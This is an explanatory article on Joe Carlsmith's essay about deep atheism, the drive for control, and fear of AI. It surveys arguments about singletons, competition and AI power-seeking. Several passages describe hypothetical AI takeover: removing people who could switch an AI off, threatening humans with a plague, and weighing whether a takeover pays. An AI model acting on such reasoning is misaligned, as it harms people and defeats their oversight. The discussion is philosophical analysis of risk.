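# Joe Carlsmith's "When 'yang' goes wrong": fear of AI and the drive to control everything

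## What the essay is about and the terms it uses

*When "yang" goes wrong* (2024), by Joe Carlsmith, is an essay on the philosophy behind one influential form of the fear of AI. The fear is that AI systems more capable than people will take control of the world, and perhaps kill everyone, in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to frame and popularise this fear, combines it with a much broader distrust of nature, most human institutions and intelligence itself. Carlsmith shares much of this outlook, and says that Yudkowsky and others with similar views were central to first getting him worried. But he thinks that people who distrust whatever they do not control can slide into wanting to control everything, without quite deciding to. Human cultures have long been wary of people who want this, and Carlsmith asks readers to take that wariness seriously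 even when those people mean well and have good reasons to be afraid.

Carlsmith posted the essay on 8 January 2024, as the third of ten in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can do.) When he wrote about the dangers of control in this essay, Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He had been there full-time since the start of 2019 and came to lead the team that studied what was at stake in advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to the AI company Anthropic to help shape the character of its model, Claude (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company intends for the model.

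### Yang and yin

Carlsmith borrows the terms "yin" and "yang" from Chinese cosmology but uses them more narrowly. He uses yang for the active side of how an agent relates to the world, which includes doing, steering and controlling, and yin for the receptive side, which includes listening, letting go and leaving things as they are. He sets aside the traditional associations with light, temperature and gender. In an October 2024 lecture on the series at Stanford, he called his version "yin and yang sub Joe".

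Carlsmith sees good in yang, although the essay's title could suggest otherwise. To prevent that misreading, he opens the last essay of the series, "Loving a world you don't trust", with a long passage in praise of yang. Curing a disease is yang, and so was fighting the Nazis. At the Second World War memorial in Washington, he looked at a wall of four thousand gold stars, each standing for a hundred American dead, and wrote, "It's not a yin thing." Yin can be an excuse for laziness. A character in a Yudkowsky short story complains that wizards talk about the balance of nature precisely when they don't want to bother helping anyone, and Carlsmith has some sympathy with the complaint.

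Carlsmith does not use "yang" to mean strength or "yin" to mean weakness. In *On green*, the eighth essay, one of his models of yin is the wizard Ogion from Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*. Ogion once prevented an earthquake by speaking to a mountain, yet he lets rain fall on him when he could keep it off with magic, as other wizards do. Carlsmith distinguishes this from accepting what you are too weak to change, which even the most power-hungry person sometimes has to do, and resents. Some people also enjoy encountering things they have not mastered. His main example is love, which requires somebody else who can surprise you.

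The confusion with politics is harder to clear up because Carlsmith partly encourages it. He calls the conflict between "top down" and "bottom up" a variant of yang and yin, with tyranny at one end and anarchy at the other. But he also describes the most extreme accelerationists, who want technology and markets to race ahead, as worshippers of yang, even though they usually prefer bottom-up to top-down. I think both descriptions can be right if yang and yin describe an agent's stance towards a particular thing. Someone who leaves a market alone gives up control over it, while the firms in it compete for power as hard as they can.

 

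Carlsmith does not say this explicitly, but it makes his two remarks consistent. It also fits his smaller examples, such as a man who is all yang when he sets out to "fix" his partner, though no government is involved.

### Shallow and deep atheism

Shallow atheism is the familiar denial that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God made the world. In the second essay, "Deep atheism and AI risk", Carlsmith approaches it through the suffering of animals. Some wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, and the larvae eat their way out. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A mother crab eats her young. Deer burned alive in forest fires millions of years ago, which is hard to explain by the common answer from believers that evil came from creatures misusing the freedom God gave them. One of Yudkowsky's own examples is less well supported, though the argument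 doesn't need it. He reports an experiment in which beetles bred for small populations began eating eggs and larvae, but Carlsmith did not find that result in the paper Yudkowsky cites.

Carlsmith defines deep atheism as a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence. A person can give up God and still trust something else, such as tradition, science, evolution or their parents, to make things turn out well. The deep atheist tries to give up those comforts too. Carlsmith's model case is Yudkowsky, who wrote that he felt no moment of disbelief when his brother Yehuda died at nineteen: "I knew what kind of universe I lived in." In *Notes on deep atheism*, Michael Nielsen (2025) observes that experiences like this often change a person's instinctive stance more than their scientific beliefs. Nielsen describes the deep atheist's universe as hostile or indifferent. Carlsmith emphasizes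 the indifference, and Yudkowsky says he does not believe the universe is evil.

Carlsmith reconstructs a rough argument for expecting indifference before looking at the evidence. Of all the possible ways to arrange the matter in a room, a few contain happy people and a few contain people in pain, but the vast majority are neither good nor bad. So unless something has steered the matter towards the good arrangements, we should expect one that is neither. Carlsmith told his Stanford audience that this is "not at all an airtight argument", and the second essay contains two good reasons for doubting it. First, the conclusion depends on what you value. Anyone who thinks that a good world is simply one without suffering should expect most arrangements to be fine. Second, evidence can quickly override a starting guess. Very few arrangements of atoms are cars, but someone standing next to a car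 can still be confident that it is one. A careful person could in principle look around and find that her parents are sane and her civilisation competent. Yudkowsky looked and found otherwise, but that is a judgement about the facts, which other careful people can dispute.

Yudkowsky prizes intelligence, but he distrusts the idea that a mind will become good by becoming clever. Intelligence helps an agent get what it wants, but its wants have to come from somewhere else. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess engine, which will keep playing chess however strong it gets and won't at some point decide to help the meek. He also describes a mind in which one part sorts situations into kinds and another part acts to bring about certain kinds. A builder could, in principle, connect the second part to any kind. The stock example is the paperclipper, an AI that seizes all resources for a worthless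 goal such as making paperclips. If a paperclipper took up moral philosophy, it might use it to work out which bent pieces of metal count as paperclips.

This picture draws on moral anti-realism, the view that no moral truths hold independently of what anyone values. But the fear of AI doesn't depend on anti-realism. It requires only that an AI could be very capable and still have worthless aims. A moral realist might hope that a clever enough AI would discover the moral truth and follow it, much as we expect aliens to agree with us about arithmetic. Few realists hope for that much, though, and many accept that an AI could know what is right and not care, the way people accept an argument for giving money away and then keep the money.

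That possibility connects deep atheism to the fear of misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. The more intelligent a machine with a worthless goal is, the more harm it can do. If it can out-plan everyone, it may take the resources people need to live, or remove the people who might switch it off. This doesn't establish how likely the AIs that companies actually build are to turn out this way, which Carlsmith regards as mostly a technical question for people who study how AI systems work and behave.

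### Treadwell and the bears

Carlsmith opens the series with a case where distrust would have saved two lives. The first essay, "Gentleness and the artificial Other", retells *Grizzly Man*, Werner Herzog's documentary about the environmental activist Timothy Treadwell. Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in an Alaskan national park, filming them, petting them and telling them he loved them. He refused to carry bear mace or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Herzog saw "the overwhelming indifference of nature", not kinship, in the faces of the bears Treadwell filmed.

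Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see bears as fellow creatures but wrong to expect the same regard in return. Carlsmith compares Treadwell with Craig Foster, a filmmaker who dived every day in a South African kelp forest until an octopus came to ride on his hand. Foster was just as gentle and came to no harm, but he had little to fear from an octopus. Gentleness carries little risk for the stronger party, and the worry about AI is that people will be the weaker one.

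Carlsmith recognizes that the comparison between AIs and bears is imperfect. Unlike bears, AIs are built by people, and companies train them to seem human. An AI might also have its own reasons to seem more human than it is. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to understand us extremely well, rather than look at us with a bear's blank stare, but that understanding doesn't guarantee mercy. In the final essay, he explained that he had wanted the image of Treadwell's death to keep "the costs of the wrong yin" in view.

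Treadwell should have had a fence to keep out the bears, but Carlsmith worries about how far this kind of protection should go. Letting go of something you care about means trusting whatever will shape it instead, and a deep atheist trusts very little. Yudkowsky writes of a future that human values do not guide, "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes." The obvious people to steer are those who share your values, and nobody shares them more exactly than you do. A person can therefore start from a sensible fear of bears and end up wanting to control the universe. Carlsmith claims that deep atheism tends in this direction, though nothing forces anyone to go all the way. Constant vigilance takes a lot of effort, and a consistent sceptic might distrust herself too.

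### What Carlsmith is not claiming

This is the third essay in the series, and it partly serves to connect the first two, which introduce the bears and deep atheism, to the fourth, which takes up the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI want too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith gives his own settled view only at the end of the series, where he is "quite sympathetic" to the deep atheist's distrust of nature and bare intelligence but denies that distrust has to exclude other attitudes. For example, a father may love his five-year-old son without trusting him with the family finances. Carlsmith has described the series as "more of a meditation" than a case for one thesis, and the third essay does not offer a tight proof.

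The essay does not make a forecast, describe how some future tyranny might come about, or propose a policy. Carlsmith says he will not discuss how much risk of dictatorship is worth running against which threats, though he calls it "a question to really not get wrong". In introducing the series, he writes that he is concerned with the "philosophical momentum" of a set of ideas, more than with whether Yudkowsky in particular follows them to the end. This is fairer to Yudkowsky, but it also makes the charge harder to answer, because a defender would have to show that the ideas do not tend towards an alarming conclusion, not just that Yudkowsky rejects it.

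Carlsmith had misgivings about the project. He acknowledged that he might not live to see AGI. He also worried that the essays would encourage people to argue about AI as a clash of grand ideologies, when getting concrete predictions right matters most, and he called such philosophy "distracting candy" for anyone avoiding the technical problems. Above all, he did not want readers to mistake their opinion of Yudkowsky's philosophy for an opinion about the danger from AI. A fundamentalist Christian can object to an AI that kills everyone, and so can a solipsist, who doubts that other people exist but doesn't want to die.

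## The argument for a single ruler, and where it can fail

Plenty of people would put up a fence against bears without wanting to rule the universe. Carlsmith traces how a deep atheist could get from the one to the other. He describes a drift in attitude and never lays it out formally, but as an argument it would go roughly like this:

1. We can't trust nature, or any other process outside our control, to produce what we value.
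2. Competition is one of those processes, and it rewards whoever gives up other values for power.
3. So people with good values will eventually lose, unless someone ends the competition.
4. Only a ruler too strong for anyone to challenge could end it for good.
5. So someone with good values had better become that ruler.

Hardly anyone defends all five in a row, but the blogger Scott Alexander came close.

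### From Moloch to a Gardener

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, names uncoordinated competition after a god who demanded child sacrifice. In one of his examples, fishermen would all do better if everyone used a filter, but they can't punish anyone who doesn't. Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen such traps in the essay. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination have so far kept the traps from taking full effect. Alexander expects technology to weaken these protections until competition eliminates art, love and even consciousness, because they all use resources that a rival could save by doing without them.

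Alexander's remedy is a "Gardener" over the entire universe who optimizes for human values. "I really do want to rule the universe," he writes, though not personally. He would like humans, or something that respects humans, to have the job. He recognizes that if one authority has a god's-eye view, "you risk Stalin", but if nobody has authority, Moloch wins. He calls this a really hard problem, but by the end he says the Gardener is the only way out, and Carlsmith concludes that Alexander will risk Stalin, "at least substantially".

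The Gardener is a kind of singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). A dictatorship could be a singleton, but a democratic world republic would also qualify, and so might a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. People can flee a bad state, and better-run neighbours can overtake it or show its citizens another way to live. Under a bad singleton, people would have nowhere to flee, and Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control might make it permanent.

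Bostrom later described a danger that could justify taking such a risk. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments ban physics and confiscate glass. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities, and the authorities rely on informants and on-the-spot executions. Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop small groups, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and motives vary so much that a few people would destroy everything. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population,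 or the loss of over half of world output for more than a decade.

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and warned against relying too much on governance. Carlsmith treats the vulnerable world as a special case, since by definition a catastrophe follows unless the world changes how it is run, so it doesn't show that competition in general needs a ruler. On AI, he reasons from cases most people already accept, such as that it should be illegal to build bioweapons in your basement. He argues that if the logic behind that law also applies to AI, we should follow it.

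Yudkowsky's reasons are closer to Bostrom's than to Alexander's. He generally expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid Moloch's traps, but he also expects that somebody will build an AI that kills everyone. In his view, the only way to save humanity was for someone to use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building such an AI. His example was burning all the GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he said he wasn't advocating this and meant only to indicate roughly how much power the act would take. Carlsmith asks what else someone who can burn all the GPUs could do.

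Yudkowsky has since argued publicly for a different remedy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares ask governments to agree to a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligence, and to back it with force if necessary. Such a treaty still requires somebody able to stop everyone, but it is far from a Gardener because it gives that power to many governments and limits it to one purpose.

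### Distrusting something that isn't a person

A commenter on Carlsmith's second essay on the forum LessWrong objected to the first step of the argument. Trust and distrust are feelings we have about people, the commenter wrote, so anyone who distrusts nature is treating it as a person. On this view, deep atheism is closer to belief in God than ordinary atheism is. A more thorough atheist would stop attributing thoughts and desires to nature, and perhaps also to governments, corporations and AI.

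Some of this is only about wording. A deep atheist can say that nature contains nothing that reliably looks after us, a prediction that involves no feelings about anyone. Alexander also knows that Moloch isn't real. In a passage of his essay excerpted in *Notes From Moloch*, he says that picturing the system as an agent makes it clearer how far it is from being one.

But the objection does weaken the argument for a ruler. If nature is merely indifferent, some parts of it will be dangerous and others will be fine, and we have to find out which. Wanting to defeat it everywhere would make sense if it were an enemy. Someone building a levee needs to know how high the river rises, but she doesn't need an opinion about rivers in general or control over all of them.

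Another reader doubted that argument could settle whether deep atheism is true, because the view rests on intuitions too complicated to write down, and advised against trying to believe in it. That seems right about the general attitude, but the claim about competition is specific enough for evidence to bear on it.

### Does competition destroy good values?

Carlsmith says that to judge Alexander's claim, we would need to know how uncompetitive the various kinds of goodness are, how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate, and where our economy is heading. He also notes that Alexander is less gloomy in places. Alexander gives goodness its own god, Elua, whose enemies keep meeting with "unfortunate accidents". Carlsmith is puzzled about why goodness would have an advantage over a desire for paperclips if it is just one set of goals among many.

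The AI researcher Beren Millidge offers an answer in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a talk from December 2025. He points out that human values came out of fierce competition. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured friendship and affection, along with the anger that makes us punish cheats. Competition also doesn't leave only one winner. Plankton compete about as hard as anything on Earth, yet a great many kinds still exist. When one species becomes very successful, others evolve to counter it. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues more simply that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that things look much better if they are only 95% selfish.

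Millidge says competition produces cooperation only when the competitors have roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and memories of who cheated last time. They also need to be too limited to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, because otherwise they have no use for rules like "don't steal". AIs might not meet these conditions. One could become far stronger than the others, or two could merge instead of learning to get along. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the talk doubted that competition among very capable AIs would favour love, play or liberalism, and also mentioned merging and copying. The criticism is fair, because although human history shows that competition can produce kindness, humans couldn't copy themselves.

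### An example with numbers

Suppose, then, that good values do put the groups that hold them at some disadvantage. Even a small disadvantage is worrying because it compounds. Take two groups that start out equal. The first reinvests everything and grows 10% each period. The second grows 9% because it spends the difference on things it values, such as music and looking after the old. After *n* periods, the first group is (1.10/1.09)ⁿ times as large as the second.

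| Periods | Size of first group relative to second | Second group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 times | 29% |
| 250 | 9.8 times | 9% |
| 500 | 96 times | 1% |

After 500 periods the second group is about five billion billion times its original size, so it hasn't become poor. It is in trouble only if the two groups need the same limited resources, or if the first can use its size to take what the second has. Nobody could keep growing like this in a finite universe, and if both groups stopped growing after 100 periods, the second would still have 29% of the total.

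The second group could also wait. If it copied the first, grew at 10%, and bought its music at the end, it would have half of everything. Even if it spent freely for 100 periods before it started saving, its share would stay at 29% from then on. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers the general idea that whatever an AI with bad goals could do to gain influence over the future, a similarly sized group of humans could do too. He thinks this assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to work with. He therefore describes the benefit of caring more about the long run as a one-time advantage, and he suggests that a majority could win some of it back by taxing savers.

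People wouldn't have to do the growing themselves. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025, Carlsmith separates the work from the values that direct it. If a parent hires a security guard, the guard does the work of protecting the children, but that work still serves the parent's concern for them. Carlsmith is sure that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI, but human values might still do well if AIs worked on their behalf.

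Waiting suits some values better than others. Someone who wants as many happy minds as possible in the distant future loses little by saving for 500 periods, but someone who wants to look after her own parents can't wait that long. A group that has spent all that time acting like a ruthless accumulator may also have become one. Carlsmith worries about this too, because agents that start to value power for its own sake may have an edge, and competition would then push everyone in that direction.

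The two groups might instead agree to divide the territory and not fight, or to cap their spending on weapons. Either agreement works as long as both groups would rather use their resources for something else.

### Locusts

Carlsmith thinks *Meditations on Moloch* treats two problems as one, though they need different solutions. One is failure to coordinate, as in an arms race, where both sides would be happier with fewer weapons and so have a reason to cooperate. Coordination is hard, but better technology may make it easier, and Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such losses. The other, harder problem arises when good values are at a disadvantage and the other side doesn't want to stop.

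Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", an agent that only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If you race one across the universe, it burns all of each galaxy it reaches to get to the next one slightly faster. You can't copy that, because you wanted the galaxy for something. Even a paperclipper wouldn't do it, and you and the paperclipper could agree not to. The locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn galaxies.

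A rival might also have less exotic advantages, such as being willing to lie when you aren't, or to win through tyranny or cruelty when using those methods would spoil the victory for you. Christiano adds that an AI could gain an edge by threatening humans with an engineered plague, though he notes that AIs would depend on complex infrastructure, which might be a bigger or smaller weakness than humans' vulnerability to plague. In another of his cases, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% can't make the same threat, because they want the world to survive.

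How much this matters depends partly on physics. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it with few resources, locusts can't take it. One commenter on the talk thought this was about 80% likely and estimated that ignoring locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. Others replied that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. Nobody is in a position to know, and Carlsmith sounded amused that people so often tell him they are confident about space warfare.

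Carlsmith also admitted that locusts are "a little cheat-sy" as an example, because he had picked the one rival that wants exactly what everyone else would bargain to avoid. Nothing guarantees that anyone will build one. A universe of locusts might also still have some value. They would need to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and fight each other, and if consciousness comes with being an intelligent, self-reflective agent, they would be conscious. He was less hopeful that there would be pleasure, and less hopeful still that the strong would be kind to the weak.

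Carlsmith concluded that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locust-like values from taking over. This also frightens him, because stopping new kinds of agents before they become powerful reminds him of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. When an audience member said the conclusion sounded like what liberal democracy already does to capitalism, Carlsmith more or less agreed and said you need the right mix of bottom-up and top-down.

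This leaves only a small part of the argument for a single ruler. A ban on locusts would have to reach everywhere and last a very long time, so it might well require a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, but it wouldn't require anyone to decide what the rest of the universe is for. Christiano points out that a majority can stop a dangerous minority without having to out-compete it.

### Accepting power and seizing it

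Even if a single ruler would be useful, not everyone with goals has a reason to become one. Carlsmith jokes that, on the bleakest view of AI, you can't fetch a cup of coffee unless you are dictator of the universe. Being dictator might make the coffee slightly more certain, but most of us are satisfied with just the coffee, as is any agent with modest wants. An agent that cares only about what happens this week has no use for power next year. However, Carlsmith adds that an agent with limited goals might still build a successor without those limits.

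Carlsmith also thinks it matters how an agent would get the power. Many people would accept control of the world if they could have it without giving anything up or doing anything wrong. He calls this "super super different" from trying to become dictator, and finds it strange to say that someone who would merely accept power is seeking it. In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he explained that when taking power has downsides, whether a takeover is worthwhile for an AI depends on how much it would gain, how likely it is to succeed, and how good its life would be otherwise. If power is widely spread and the AI has some inhibitions, a takeover may well not be worthwhile.

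Inhibitions matter because they can work even when goals differ. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith expects much of our safety to come from AIs that refuse to go rogue in roughly the way an honest person refuses to steal. Such an AI needn't want the same distant future we do. Inhibitions like these also let people live next door to somebody whose idea of utopia they would hate.

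Even someone with modest goals may seek power for fear that somebody worse will get it. Carlsmith told Patel that differences in values become more worrying when there is a "ring of power" that anyone could grab. So the argument is most persuasive when a single winner could take everything and everyone believes it. Carlsmith thinks the claim that nearly all capable AIs would seek power in dangerous ways is one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk. He sees that weakness as a key source of hope, though he still finds the risk disturbingly high.

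### Worshipping the winner

A person frightened by the Gardener might stop resisting competition and cheer for it instead. Carlsmith thinks this can be an even worse mistake.

Carlsmith starts with Friedrich Nietzsche, though he admits he hasn't read much Nietzsche. In the passages Carlsmith quotes, every body strives to become master over all space and joins with others only to "conspire together for power", and life itself "simply is will to power". Carlsmith thinks this resembles a simplified version of Yudkowsky's picture, in which agents with different goals compete for control of the universe. But Yudkowsky wants power for the sake of other things, such as a future full of living beings who look at the world with wonder. He doesn't admire power for itself or think life is about power.

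Carlsmith finds more of Nietzsche in the accelerationists, though many of them hold a much milder view. They think technology and growth are generally good, and they haven't heard a convincing argument that AI will kill everyone. They expect free markets to lead to much conscious flourishing, and they trust people building things more than planners. This forecast might be correct. Its weak point, as Carlsmith told a questioner at his 2025 talk, is that markets serve whoever has money. If unconscious AIs had most of it, a market could thrive without conscious flourishing, for example with one AI selling staples to another that makes paperclips.

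The philosopher Nick Land goes much further. Carlsmith cites him as excited about AIs wiping out humans and as siding with Moloch against Elua, though he allows that Land may just be a nihilist. The purest form of this view is the worship of strength wherever it leads, and Carlsmith thinks very few accelerationists would accept it. But he sees a hint of it in Beff Jezos, the founder of the effective accelerationism movement. Jezos describes life as a fire that seeks out free energy, and says the universe "wants to produce more entropy". As physics, this is a prediction about what will happen, but Carlsmith thinks Jezos also treats it as advice about what to do.

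Carlsmith objects that winning doesn't make the winner good. If strength is all that matters, it matters just as much when the strong put people in prison camps, or when self-replicating grey goo kills people. Some admirers of strength would answer the example of strong Nazis by predicting that the Nazis won't be strong. Perhaps they won't, but that doesn't settle whether their strength would be good. Somebody who thinks strength is good only when it leads to good things would say that a strong Nazi regime would be bad.

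Carlsmith thinks people who worship the winner aren't atheist enough. They have replaced trust in God with trust in the "thermodynamic will of the universe", which cares about them no more than the bears cared about Treadwell. He also suggests that if they only want to be on the winning side, they have picked the wrong one, because as far as we know, the universe will end in empty space and random noise whether or not anyone helps.

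## Whether people who fear power-seeking AI want the same power

Unlike people who worship strength, Yudkowsky wants power only as a means to other ends, but so does a paperclipper, which wants power to make paperclips.

### Values plus power

Carlsmith traces this resemblance to a simplified picture of agents that he finds in Yudkowsky's writings. In this picture, an agent has a "heart", which is whatever it ultimately values, and some "oomph", which is the intelligence and power to get it. Economists would call the heart a utility function, a ranking of all the ways the world could go. Once agents are clever enough, history becomes a competition for oomph between agents with different hearts. They fight, trade and perhaps merge, and many die. No heart is objectively right. One agent or a group of them probably wins and uses the galaxies for whatever it likes, though Carlsmith allows that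 the struggle might never end.

If nearly any capable agent will seek power because power helps with nearly any goal, it is odd to complain that the paperclipper is greedy or wants every resource for its own purposes, since the same is true of everyone else. On this view, the only thing wrong with the paperclipper is that it wants paperclips. Humans also wanted the galaxies, for something better, but lost them because "the AI hunted harder".

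If every capable agent seeks power, then seeking power can't be what makes the paperclipper worse than the rest, but it could still be bad in all of them, just as theft would still do harm in a town where everyone stole. The view that agents differ only in how they would use power also leaves out how they get it, and running for office is very different from poisoning the other candidate. Carlsmith notes that good people put ethical limits on their ambitions. A defender of this view could count those limits as part of an agent's values, but then agents' values differ in more than how they would use power, and humans and paperclippers no longer look so similar.

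### Bob and Lincoln

On the values-plus-power picture, every agent seeks power, so if you hear that "Bob is over there seeking power," whether to worry depends on whether he wants what you want. Most people would worry anyway, and Carlsmith gives several reasons why. Many people want power, money or status for its own sake, so Bob may never do the good things he promised. People with power also become corrupt and make excuses for themselves, and Stalin is an extreme example. Carlsmith credits the researcher Carl Shulman with another possible reason, which is that early humans may have killed power-hungry bullies often enough to shape everyone's moral instincts.

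Partly because of this history, people have built institutions that don't depend on knowing Bob's motives. Individual rights and checks and balances constrain good rulers as well as bad ones. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, meet the same suspicion when they do this on a large scale. Carlsmith believes most of them when they answer that they are trying to do good, but he adds that "sincerity can be scary, too".

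A less flattering explanation is that people dislike power only when someone else has it. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, as Nietzsche did. It would explain how someone could fear a paperclipper's power and feel fine about their own. But it doesn't fit well with term limits, which people often support even for leaders they voted for. They may just be protecting themselves in case their side loses later, but that still gives them a reason to limit everyone's power, regardless of who has the best values.

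An ordinary reason not to take power yourself is that somebody else would use it better. If Abraham Lincoln is wiser than you, maybe he should be president. Carlsmith points out that this argument weakens if people can upgrade their own minds. In Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI can "foom", or improve itself very quickly to godlike ability while keeping its values. If you and Lincoln could do the same, you could both become as wise and well informed as you liked. Unless one of you was better at upgrading, the main difference left would be your values, and you would presumably trust your own.

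But you would have to take power before you became wise. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the sixth essay in the series, Carlsmith imagines that your mother is drowning and you can either save her or ask a genie what to do. The genie may correctly tell you that you should have saved her, when it is too late to do so. Someone who takes over the world to find out whether he should have can make the same kind of mistake, however much he understands afterwards. He will also have chosen how to improve himself, and a vain man may not choose humility. Wisdom was also only part of the case for Lincoln, because he had won an election, which private self-improvement can't provide.

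### What smarter planners could still get wrong

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, have a similar reply to warnings about control. They accept that attempts to plan an economy, design a perfect city or alter an ecosystem have often gone badly, but say the planners were ignorant and weak compared with what people might become. Carlsmith finds that the people around Yudkowsky know about these failures, at least from blog posts, but he also hears suggestions that perhaps the communists just needed better AI. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous ask God for the serenity to accept what they can't change. Transhumanists hope to need much less of that serenity because they expect to be able to change more.

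The strength of this reply depends on why the plans failed. Suppose a city official knocks down a neighbourhood to build something better. If she didn't know how much the old people there relied on each other, a better model of the city might have stopped her. If she knew and didn't care, because the residents couldn't remove her from office, a better model would only have helped her do it more efficiently. Central planners can have both problems at once, when they don't know what everyone needs and the people who could tell them are afraid to. A much smarter planner might work out more for herself, but it would be no safer to tell her she was wrong.

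Self-deception is a harder case. Someone who could inspect and edit her own mind might remove her bias in her own favour, but she would have to want to, and clever people are good at finding reasons not to make such changes.

More knowledge doesn't always help, even when nobody is abusing their power. The man who sets out to "fix" his partner might mean well and know exactly what would make her happier, but he still shouldn't change her without asking, because it's her life.

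### Hanson's complaint

Robin Hanson thinks people who fear AI are making a mistake of this kind about their own descendants. In 2023 he recorded conversations with people who disagreed about AI risk, and he concluded in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023) that the best single explanation for their differences was that some people "other" the AIs more, treating them as *them* in a contest with *us*. He says worried people tend to see AIs as selfish, deceptive, much alike and good at conspiring, in the way that people partial to their own nation often think badly of foreigners. He admits that the cause can run either way, since someone with good evidence that AIs are dangerous would also come to treat them as outsiders.

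In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, Hanson gives an evolutionary explanation for the fear of AI. People are wary of creatures unlike themselves, and this wariness often served our ancestors well. But evolution also favours helping one's descendants, even very strange ones, and Hanson regards AIs as our "mind children". Our ancestors had few chances to help anyone beyond their great-grandchildren, so we have no instinct to side with distant descendants. A reader replied that people also evolved to fear predators and parasites, and that an advanced AI may be more like those than like a grandchild.

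He also expects human values to change enormously even without AI. He argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that human cultures are very flexible, that they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People might then live to see more powerful descendants who don't share their values. In a 2012 comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson called the attempt to prevent this "value totalitarianism", though he conceded that it deserved consideration. He was wary of the global power someone would need to stop every team from creating descendants with unapproved values.

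Carlsmith discusses the complaint in his fourth essay, "Does AI risk 'other' the AIs?", and rejects much of it. He says that Yudkowsky and people like him don't care that AI minds run on silicon, and are generally willing to care about an AI's welfare. He also argues that fear of difference is sometimes reasonable, such as when someone differs from you in that he likes to murder people.

A lot depends on whether AIs will be dangerous. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that companies will design AIs to fit into roles made for humans, and that law will restrain them as it restrains us. He gives the example that most working adults today could try to kill all the retired people and take their things. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment, and because anyone who starts such a revolution might be a target of the next one. The example is less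 reassuring than he intends, because workers expect to retire one day, while AIs don't expect to become human. Carlsmith objects that an AI can do a human job without having anything like human values, and he doubts that laws would go on protecting people if AIs had most of the hard power.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave Hanson better support, arguing that smart people could defeat everyone else if they banded together, but they don't see themselves as a side, and AIs might not either. Another commenter answered that unless many of the AIs are reliably on our side, the result may be much the same for us.

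Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about human descendants more seriously. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad to have the values they have, including beings who want as much suffering as possible, so it makes more sense to ask whether the Greeks would be glad. If Aristotle would have come to agree that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, and the Greeks would be horrified by us however long they thought about it, it is hard to see why we should copy their restraint and let our descendants become just as horrifying to us.

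Hanson could answer that the future won't be so horrifying. He expects even weird AI descendants to inherit a lot from us, including humour, love, stories and law. How much human values have changed in the past is also open to dispute. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts that the AI researcher Katja Grace asked Hanson whether they had really changed that much. He said they had, on gender, family, work and religion, among other things. Carlsmith suspects that the Greeks would be less appalled by us than Hanson thinks.

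Still, Carlsmith feels some discomfort about controlling what future people value, even if the alternative is a worthless future. He doesn't think such control has to be brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral rules, you haven't done anything to Sally's mind. But he recognizes that the way companies now train AIs is less like choosing a button and raises a more serious worry about brainwashing.

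### If other people can't be trusted either

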